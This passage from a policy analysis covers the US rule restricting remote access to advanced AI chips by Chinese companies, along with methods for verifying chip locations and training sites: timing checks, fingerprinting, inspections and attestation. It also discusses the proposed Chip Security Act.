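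The control on weights never had any effect, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Even if enforced, the control would have missed many Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights.

After that decision, exporters asked whether the 2023 headquarters test had lapsed too, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of it into its new worldwide provision. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that it had not, so a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary still needed a licence. The guidance also said that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators didn't have to stop using the chips they already had.

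| Rule | Event that triggers the licence requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Delivery of chips to China | In force, with later changes |
| November 2023 | Sale to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed country | In force |
| January 2025 (AI Diffusion Rule) | Export of chips almost anywhere, or of certain weights | Never enforced |
| November 2026 | Supply of chips to a data centre that serves such a company remotely | In force |

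Meanwhile, the US government had made direct sales to China somewhat easier. Since January 2026, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials have reviewed applications to export chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. They still apply a presumption of denial to applications from Chinese companies elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese developer therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Johor.

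### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed the remote access rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. According to the agency's press release, BIS (2026), the rule is meant to bring protections for remote access closer to the controls on physical shipment.

Summaries often describe the rule as treating remote access as an export, but its structure is less direct. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if three conditions are met:

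1. It exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips, or equipment containing them.
2. It has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that gives direct or indirect access to computing power to, or for, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a Group D:5 country.
3. The access exceeds 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

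A cluster of 760 H100s, each sustaining 500 trillion operations a second, would need about ten months to perform 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than eight years to reach California's threshold of 10^26. A Chinese company below the TPP threshold can fine-tune models or run a modest service, but it can't train a frontier model fast enough to be useful. The company whose engineers carried the suitcases would probably have exceeded the TPP threshold, since 300 servers with eight H100s each have a TPP of about 38 million.

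The threshold is based on computing capacity, while the European and Californian thresholds are based on the number of operations in a training run. Only the developer knows that number, but a data-centre operator knows before training begins how many chips it is renting out. The disadvantage is that the operator can't tell from capacity alone whether a customer is training a model or running one, so the rule covers both.

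Dividing the chips between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance their workloads as a single whole. American rules normally exempt foreign-made products with only a small share of American content, but that exemption doesn't apply here, so a server assembled abroad counts if it contains the covered chips.

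The rule also covers a later change of use. Suppose a Thai company imports 4,000 H100s under licence to serve local banks, and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a developer in Hangzhou. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of 15.8 million, so the company needs a new licence even though no chip has moved. If it rents out only 500, with a combined TPP of 7.9 million, it doesn't need one under this provision.

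In each case a supplier, such as the exporter or the data centre's owner or operator, must get the licence, and the developer in Hangzhou doesn't have to apply. BIS decides each application individually. The requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

The rule has three deadlines:

- **21 December 2026:** shipments that were already on their way when the rule took effect must be complete.
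- **19 January 2027:** public comments on the rule close.
- **17 February 2027:** data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold must have a licence to continue, or face restrictions on future chip supplies.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). This exemption covers only the shipping licence, so an American cloud company in Johor still needs a licence to serve a Chinese developer above the threshold.

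It is less clear whether the rule covers chips that never leave the United States. Its preamble refers to data centres "wherever located", but its summary mentions overseas data centres, and the licence requirement depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer. Wiley's lawyers conclude that BIS has narrowed its 2009 position without abandoning it entirely. A bill from Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would settle the question by extending export controls to remote access itself.

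### What cloud providers must know about their customers

A supplier can't avoid the licence requirement by failing to ask who its customers are. American export law defines knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and lets officials infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. BIS also requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

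The provider has to look past the name on the account. If a start-up in Singapore orders 1,000 H100s for six months and belongs to a holding company whose parent is in Shenzhen, the provider is serving a Chinese company. If the customer is a reseller, the provider has to find out who uses the chips, because the rule covers indirect access. This may be difficult for a small provider, since the reseller has a commercial reason to keep its customer list private.

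The AI Diffusion Rule would have required providers to ask what a customer planned to do with a model. A customer's ownership is easier to check than its plans, because company registers and contracts record at least some of it, while a customer can misstate or change its plans. Rental records could also help an auditor later find out where a developer trained a model.

Nvidia had already told foreign cloud providers that buy its chips, in early November 2026, that at least 51% of their revenue had to come from outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). A provider with revenue of $1 billion could then have earned up to $490 million from Chinese customers. The government's threshold is far lower, since 760 H100s would bring in about $17 million a year if each rented for $2.50 an hour.

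### Early effects

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would rent about 570,000 chips for a year at $2.50 an hour each.

The figure combines delays with cancellations, and a delayed contract may go ahead once the provider has a licence. The rule may also not be the only cause. Nvidia had just introduced its revenue condition, and SemiAnalysis's own article, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), notes that suppliers and investors were holding back from anything related to China.

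SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to shift towards training in China and running their models abroad, which would reverse the earlier arrangement. The threshold is a greater obstacle to training because a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together, while running a model for users can be divided among many small sites near them. Foreign companies can also download a Chinese developer's published weights and use them to serve their own customers, which probably doesn't count as supplying computing power to the developer.

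Nanos and colleagues say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, the ratio in Abilene, that would be around 750,000 chips. The remote access rule does not affect chips already in the country. If the estimate is right, Chinese developers together have enough hardware for large training runs in China, though it may be spread over many owners and sites.

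### Objections from providers and host countries

Cloud providers object mainly to lost business. Udinmwen quotes one reaction to Nvidia's revenue condition: "It will definitely hurt business". Providers with several sites must also work out whether BIS would treat those sites as linked. Morrison Foerster's lawyers suggest that such companies consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest. They also identify the threshold and the method of adding up sites as issues for public comment.

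According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies. If those arrangements already needed licences, operators could face penalties for business they thought was lawful. Their best defence is the 2009 opinion, which covers access to computing power. It helps less with the purchase of the chips, because the 2023 rule applies to chips that are "for" a company with Chinese headquarters. A Malaysian operator with hundreds of customers can plausibly say that it bought chips for itself, but this is harder to argue if it built a cluster for a single Chinese tenant.

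The rule creates a risk to investment in Malaysia. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) reports that the restrictions could expose weaknesses in the country's data-centre boom, particularly in projects that depend on Chinese demand. The industry already faced questions about its financing and returns.

The separate shipping licence also affects projects with no Chinese customers. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence to import chips for local hospitals, while an American competitor in the same business park is exempt. BIS justifies the requirement by citing the risk that chips will be diverted to a destination the licence doesn't allow. The investigations into Megaspeed support that concern, but they give less reason to treat a local company worse than an American one when neither has a record of diversion.

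Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the American export system or new licence requirements. They can fairly object that the United States had permitted the rentals for years. Parekh argues that Washington had largely chosen the Malaysian route, and for good reasons. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a related case for loose controls to President Trump, arguing that American companies competing abroad would help hold back their Chinese rivals.

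Supporters of the rule think it was a mistake to permit the practice for years. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes "for years". The administration was divided. According to the BIS press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed how strongly the Commerce Department had resisted it. The department now has to process the licences and enforce the rule.

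### A foreign rule about hardware

As in the other cases, Chinese developers trained models in one country and used them in another, without breaking the rule as they understood it. The American response resembles the repeated game that Lancieri and colleagues describe. Each time buyers found a lawful way to use the chips, the government changed what its rule depended on, from the chips' destination to the location of the buyer's headquarters, and then to the location of the remote user's headquarters.

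The developers were avoiding an American rule, not a rule of the country where they deployed their models. China had no objection to the training and has no equivalent restriction to enforce against models brought home. The American restriction was meant to limit what Chinese developers could build, whereas a British copyright rule or a European safety rule is meant to protect people in the market where the model is sold.

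The EU can require developers to meet conditions on training before they enter its market, because it is concerned with models that people in Europe use. The United States could ban a Chinese model from its own market, but the developer could still offer it in China. BIS therefore has to act before training starts. It also no longer has a control on model weights, since the November rule removed the control in the AI Diffusion Rule. A developer that trains a model abroad can therefore take the weights home without an American licence for them.

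The American government can also enforce its rules by withholding chips, and copyright owners and data protection regulators have no equivalent. A data centre in Johor needs new chips every few years, and BIS can cut off the supply. Clearview could ignore European fines because it needed nothing from Europe except photographs on public websites. Britain couldn't use the same method against a developer that trained on unlicensed novels in Texas, because it doesn't control the chips there. Even for the United States, the method works only while operators have no good substitute for American chips.

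## Checking where the chips are

BIS can license a shipment of chips to Johor, but the licence achieves little if nobody can tell whether the chips stayed there. Similarly, if Heron tells a court that it trained its model in country B, the court needs independent evidence of where the chips were and what they computed.

Smuggling has made it more urgent to check where chips are. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The research group Epoch AI cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported. *Jensen Huang testifies in Congress and Nvidia strengthens chip controls*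 (Radar Digital, 2026) describes internal documents that record $13.3 billion of Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia equipment in 2024 and 2025. The documents don't show that any of the equipment reached China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Contracts and import records can't settle such a dispute because they don't show where a chip is today.

### Timing a chip's reply

A satellite receiver in each chip would be the obvious solution, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS signals often can't get through data-centre walls and that people can fake them. The leading alternative is delay-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

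1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge. This is a random number that the server has not used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it, and sends the result back. Such a signed statement is called an attestation.
3. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip. Since the number is new, nobody can pass the test by replaying an old answer.
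4. The server converts the time between challenge and reply into a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. When a server sends a chip a message and times the reply, the chip can be no farther away than the distance a signal covers in half that time. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server.

The true distance is usually much shorter than this upper bound because several things delay the reply. The chip needs time to compute its signature, cables rarely run in a straight line, and network equipment holds messages in queues. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the bound. The server can reduce the error by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply.

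A rough location is often enough for American export control. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Johor, is about 1,900 km away, so a signal from Singapore to Hainan and back needs at least 19 milliseconds in fibre. A chip that answers a Singapore server in 10 milliseconds is not in Hainan, even if the response time doesn't show which Malaysian town it is in. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* counts this imprecision as an advantage for the chip's owner, because the method doesn't reveal an exact location or expose the data on the chip.

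The margin is much smaller near a border. Hanoi is about 130 km from China, so a server there would have to get a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a site across the border. Two milliseconds of unexplained delay would make that impossible. The method also can't tell Singapore from Johor, whose city centres are a little over 20 km apart, a difference of about 0.2 milliseconds. This hardly matters to an official looking for chips in China, but it could matter a great deal to a developer that relies on Singapore's copyright exception, because a training run across the strait would come under Malaysian law.

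A second server can sometimes show that a chip has left its approved site. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Johor, so a chip in Johor can't answer a server in Bangkok in less than 14 milliseconds. If the reply arrives in 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 km of Bangkok and therefore not in Johor.

The figure of 200 km per millisecond holds for ordinary glass fibre, but signals in air travel at nearly 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light. A careful auditor would use the higher speed, because no signal can travel faster, even though it gives a looser bound. The 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 km of the server, which still excludes Hainan.

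### What a timing check misses

A timing check can confirm that a chip is near a server, but it can't locate a chip that doesn't respond. The check doesn't show whether that chip is broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in Shenzhen. Investigators would learn which chips to look into, but would have to find out what happened to them in other ways.

The method also doesn't work during shipping, when the chips have no power or network connection, so it won't expose a smuggler who diverts a crate on its way to Malaysia until somebody notices that the chips never came online. According to Harapan Daily's *U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, American authorities have used a cruder method at this stage, secretly putting tracking devices in selected shipments that they considered likely to be diverted to China.

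Officials also need a record of where each chip is supposed to be. A server may establish that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore, but that is only useful if someone knows whether the owner's licence is for Johor or Dubai. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a central registry that ties each chip to a location. The registry would need updating after every resale, including sales between foreign companies.

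Location checks are also vulnerable to deliberate interference. Someone who manipulates the network between the server and the chip can distort the measured time, and someone who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the result directly. Adding delay does little for a smuggler, because it makes a chip look farther away, and auditors are likely to visit an operator whose chips keep giving inconclusive results. Making a distant chip look close is harder. It is easiest when the auditor assumes that the network is slow, which is another reason to calculate distance using the speed of light.

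Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmark servers near countries where diversion is likely. If servers are close to the approved site, a chip that is really there responds very quickly, which leaves little room for a false response. Comparing several servers also makes it easier to notice when one gives wrong times.

### Nvidia's software and the cost of a wider system

The idea dates from 2024, when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The paper proposed a version that needs only new software, because advanced chips could already sign messages. Engineers have since built a rudimentary prototype on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* treats the prototype as evidence that the technical methods are already feasible. The prototype shows that an H100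 can take part in a location test, but it gives less evidence of how the test would hold up against an owner who wants to defeat it.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor the condition and performance of their chips across data centres. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised sites. The tool was optional at first. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) based outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool is free, and Nvidia says it will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

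Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia has not given a date for the new requirement or said whether it includes equipment that customers already own, according to the Chinese report *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (凤凰网, 2026). If it excludes that equipment, it would not cover the chips that investigators are looking for now. The requirement also does not apply to foreign companies that buy chips for their own use rather than to rent out.

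Nvidia, like its customers, may have a reason to prefer a weak check, since it earns money on every chip it sells, and it runs the servers that time the replies. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Avellar and Grunewald would let the chip manufacturers run them, which would be quicker because manufacturers also write the chips' software. A manufacturer could build the system first and hand over the servers later, but BIS would have to require the handover from the start.

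The cost of checking chips' locations is small relative to chip sales. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software solution would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald use the same figure for the chips' software alone, and add $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the network of landmark servers. The top of that range is the price of about 360 chips at $35,000 each. CSET is more cautious and calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". Following up on each chip that gives a suspicious response or none at all would add to the expense.

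CSET judged the possible methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and concluded that a central timing system backed by physical inspections would be the most robust feasible approach. It expects such a system to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. It advises BIS to let companies try different methods before prescribing one, and to make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands.

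In 2025 Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued that real-time tracking was not feasible at scale, partly because chips sit inside servers in complicated data centres and their location means little without context. Nvidia's monitoring of 100,000 chips has weakened the claim that tracking isn't feasible at scale, at least for customers who cooperate. But location still means little without context, because a developer in Beijing can use a chip all year while it stays where its licence requires.

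### Fingerprints instead of keys

A timing check relies on the chip's secret key to show which chip answered. If someone extracted the key from a chip in Malaysia, they could move the chip to China and leave another device behind to answer in its place. Smugglers have physical access to the chip, and Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced physical attacks.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying chips by small physical differences that arise during manufacturing. The test makes the many processors inside a chip race to add one to a shared counter. These differences affect which processor gets there first, and the order over many rounds serves as the chip's fingerprint.

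A fixed fingerprint would be easy to record and replay. Tee and Happel therefore start each test from a number called a seed, which sets the parts of the chip to be used and how long they wait. Each seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would record fingerprints for many seeds before selling the chip, and the server would later choose a seed it had never sent.

They rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the test ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, or 480 runs in total. For every chip and seed they stored eight runs as the reference and used the other two as if they were later checks. They then looked for the stored fingerprint closest to each new one:

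| Method | Correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

A random guess among 24 chips would be right about 4% of the time, so the fingerprints clearly carry information. But the interval for paired runs is consistent with an error rate of 1.5%, or 1,500 mistakes in 100,000 checks, and identifying one chip among 100,000 is harder than identifying one among 24. A real system's task would be easier in one respect, because the server would know which chip to expect and would only need to compare the answer with that chip's records.

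Tee and Happel tested whether they could identify the chips, not whether they could locate them. Locating them by timing may be harder. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the server's estimate of the chip's distance could be off by 2,900 km. An owner who found a way to run the test faster could hide a similar distance. To replace the key in a timing check, the fingerprint would have to run much faster or take almost exactly the same time on every run.

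Registering a chip for weekly checks over five years would also occupy it for about 100 minutes before sale, because it would need 260 seeds and eight runs of 2.9 seconds for each. Tee and Happel list other open questions, such as whether a fingerprint stays the same after transport, at a different temperature or as the chip ages. They suggest developing many different tests, so that someone who had learned to imitate one could still be caught by another.

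### Inspecting the hardware

An on-site inspector doesn't need to worry about network delays but does have to make sure the server is the right one. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The case involves about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI, or roughly 70,000 chips at $35,000 each.

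The indictment alleges that the men prepared for inspections by setting up non-working dummy servers in place of real machines that had already gone to China. The dummies carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, so anyone who only compared the stickers with a list would have found the right numbers. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection.

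Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the equipment works, look for signs of tampering with the labels, and compare the staff they meet with credentials the company sent in advance. They consider it a stronger check to ask a running chip for an attestation. A dummy server has no key to sign one with, and an inspector on site can confirm which machine is answering. This takes longer than reading a sticker, so inspectors could do it for a random sample.

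BIS would also need better records. Export filings show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many are now on site. Only certain approved data centres have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending that duty. They would also let accredited private auditors carry out inspections, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

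**Video.** Inspectors can also watch through cameras. Fixed cameras can monitor the server room continuously, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) cameras do with nuclear material, or an employee can carry a camera through the building and follow an auditor's instructions. AI can now generate convincing video in real time, so the auditor needs to make unpredictable requests, for example to open a particular rack or hold up a code the auditor has just sent. Fixed cameras can sign their footage with their own keys, and each can stand in view of another so that nobody can cover one unseen.

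**Random returns.** BIS could instead draw serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to hand those chips to a courier for delivery to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Staff there would check that each chip was genuine and then return it. The short deadline is meant to leave too little time to bring a chip back from another country.

BIS can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose an operator has secretly sold a tenth of its chips. Each request has a 90% chance of naming a chip the operator still has, so the chance that 30 requests all miss the sold ones is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. BIS would catch the operator about 96% of the time, whether the operator owned 1,000 chips or 100,000.

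The burden on the owner is modest, because data centres already replace faulty chips. BIS could also lend owners spare chips while it examined theirs. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that the operator replaced about 0.45% of them a year. Those replacements could cause false alarms. If the registry were a year out of date, about one in eight batches of 30 requests would name a chip that the owner had legitimately replaced.

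Avellar and Grunewald rate the methods for checking location as follows:

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Companies can forge papers or hide behind intermediaries |
| Video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Cost and staff time; staged equipment |
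| Random returns | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a registry and trained staff in each country |
| Delay-based verification | High | Not invasive | Blind before installation; network interference |

CSET ranks returned chips lower and considers timing checks more robust than mail-in or video checks. Neither ranking is based on a trial of all the methods against people trying to cheat. The nearest thing to such a trial is the Super Micro case, which involved on-site inspection, a method both studies rate highly. Because the methods fail in different ways, the argument for combining them is stronger than the argument for any single ranking. Avellar and Grunewald would use timing checks continuously, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports and unexplained results.

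Even a good combination of checks covers only the chips and sites that officials know about. IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities in the 1980s and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country, not only what the country had declared. Chip inspectors who visited Heron's declared data centre in B could similarly find every listed chip in place and miss a second site.

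### The Chip Security Act

American law doesn't yet require any of these checks for exported chips in general, but the Chip Security Act would. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*), and eight House members from both parties introduced a version that month (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026.

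The committee's text would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism need not be part of the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes physical measures, such as periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists company attestations and ping-based signals (the timing method) as other options.

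The Act sets these deadlines:

- **One year after enactment:** the Commerce Department must require a mechanism, and must oblige companies to report when it fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, or when there is evidence of tampering.
- **Two years after enactment:** the department must finish an assessment of stronger mechanisms.
- **Two years after that assessment:** the department's time to require the stronger mechanisms runs out. It may decide not to.

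Stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive four years after the Act passes. The May 2025 version gave the department 180 days for the first requirement and one year for the assessment. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest operator could have time to prepare. The Super Micro allegations make this a serious concern, although nothing in the quoted text prevents the department from ordering surprise visits. The Act makes a registry of exported chips optional, even though timing checks and random returns both depend on one.

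The duty covers chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. A chip that is already in Malaysia and stays with its owner would apparently not need a mechanism, so the Act would do little about existing stocks.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". The evidence for this is Foster's recollection, because the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. His account is more credible because Nvidia decided less than three weeks later to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory.

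The dispute matters legally because the Act requires verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible when it becomes law. A manufacturer that showed timing checks were infeasible could argue for paper inventories instead, though that argument is harder for a company whose own software already measures delays. The stronger part of the objection is that the checks are "untested", and CSET's proposed trial period would address this without delaying the requirement to have some mechanism.

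Nvidia has also campaigned against building "kill switches" and back doors into its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out reading it as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. A timing check only requires the chip to respond, and officials decide what to do next.

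**Progress in Congress.** Supporters are trying to attach the bill to the annual defence authorisation act, which funds the military and almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported an effort in July to include three export-control measures aimed at China. By November, Republicans wanted to use the defence bill for new limits and lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (Reuters, 2026). Another of the four, the Remote Access Security Act, covers renting chips abroad.

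On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In early December Congress had not settled the defence bill's final text. If the Chip Security Act passes with it that month, its first requirement would be due by December 2027.

Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. A system would verify the licence before a chip could connect. This would make a smuggled chip much less useful, whereas under the Chip Security Act it would only be missing from its approved site. But the licence check comes close to the kill switch that the current bill rules out, and a foreign hospital that had bought its chips legally would depend on the American licensing system to keep them running.

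## Tying a finished model to a place of training

A timing check gives the same result whether a chip in Johor is training Heron's model, answering a bank's customers or sitting idle. A court deciding which country's copyright law governed the training needs to know where the chip was, what it computed, and whether that computation produced the model now on sale.

To show that it trained a model in country B, Heron would have to establish four facts:

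1. Particular chips were in B during the relevant months.
2. A particular training job ran on those chips.
3. That job produced a particular set of weights.
4. Heron now sells a model with those weights.

Tying a model to a place of training also requires the same chips to appear in the location and job records, and the same weights to appear in the job record and the product. Auditors can identify weights by a hash, a short number that software calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

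If an auditor were 90% sure of each of the four facts, and the doubts were independent, the auditor would be only about 66% sure of all four together. A dishonest developer would fake whichever fact is easiest to fake. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, therefore judges a verification scheme by its weakest part.

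| Fact | Evidence in use | Evidence still in research |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were in B | Inspections; Nvidia's monitoring software | Fingerprints based on a chip's physical quirks |
| The job ran on them | Cloud bills and logs; signed statements about a chip's software | Devices that record traffic between servers |
| The job produced the weights | The developer's own logs and saved copies | Re-running parts of the training; proofs that reveal no secrets |
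| The weights are in the product | Hashes and signatures on published files | Certificates for each answer from a hosted model |

A developer's willingness to help prove where a model was trained depends on who needs the proof. Getty had to prove that copying took place in Britain, and Stability had no reason to assist. If Heron relied on Singapore's copyright exception in a Munich court, it would need the evidence itself and would have to collect most of it during the training run.

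### What ran on the chips

Cloud providers already log which customer had which chips and when. These logs show that Heron rented 10,000 chips, but not what it did with them. Attestation can supply some of that information.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe a mode on current chips called confidential computing, which encrypts programs and data in use so that even the data centre's operator cannot read or alter them. When a server starts in this mode, the hardware calculates a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can then confirm that a genuine chip started a particular program.

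That signature doesn't cover the data the program reads later, how long it runs or which country the server is in. To document a training run, the program itself has to hash its data and weights and add them to a signed record. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype built at Intel Labs that does this at each stage from the dataset to the deployed model, and stores the signed records in a log designed to expose later changes. Developers' usual experiment-tracking tools also keep detailed records but generally don't authenticate them, so a court would have to trust that nobody had edited them.

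Atlas slowed training by less than 8% when its developers tested it by fine-tuning small models. They left training across many machines for future work. For larger models, Asad and Grunseid measured the cost of confidential computing on a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Training took 10% to 13% longer in the better configurations and 24% longer in one that used 8-bit numbers. The whole slowdown came from encrypting traffic between the chips.

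A run on 10,000 chips would need 1,250 of these servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. In confidential mode, network equipment can't move data directly to and from a chip's memory, so the data has to pass through the server's main processor. The overhead for a frontier training run could therefore be much higher than 13%.

Confidential computing slows AI models less when they answer users' questions than when they are trained. On B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1% to 3% with well-configured software. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a performance loss of 11.5% to 20.2% on the older H100. Developers are therefore more likely to accept attestation for a deployed model than for its training run.

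Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current or next-generation chips would withstand a determined attacker. They cite individual researchers who defeated similar protections from leading companies on small budgets. By Intel's count, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in such technologies from Intel and AMD in 2024. Some flaws cannot be fixed once the chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Still, forging a signed hardware record takes far more skill than editing a log file.

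An alternative is to monitor the cables between servers. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The auditor would receive only signed hashes of the data, which would stay with the developer. Later, the auditor would pick random samples, and the developer would have to produce data that matched the hashes. Isolated computers inside the facility would check the samples and release only the result both sides had agreed to disclose.

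Cankaya aims for a design that uses existing parts and costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. It has not been built yet, and he published it partly so that engineers could find its faults.

A company renting chips may want its own proof of where they are. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes software that any customer can run inside a rented job. The software fingerprints the chip from its memory delays and times signals from public measurement points on the internet. For a rented B200, timings from 168 of these points placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 decoy locations.

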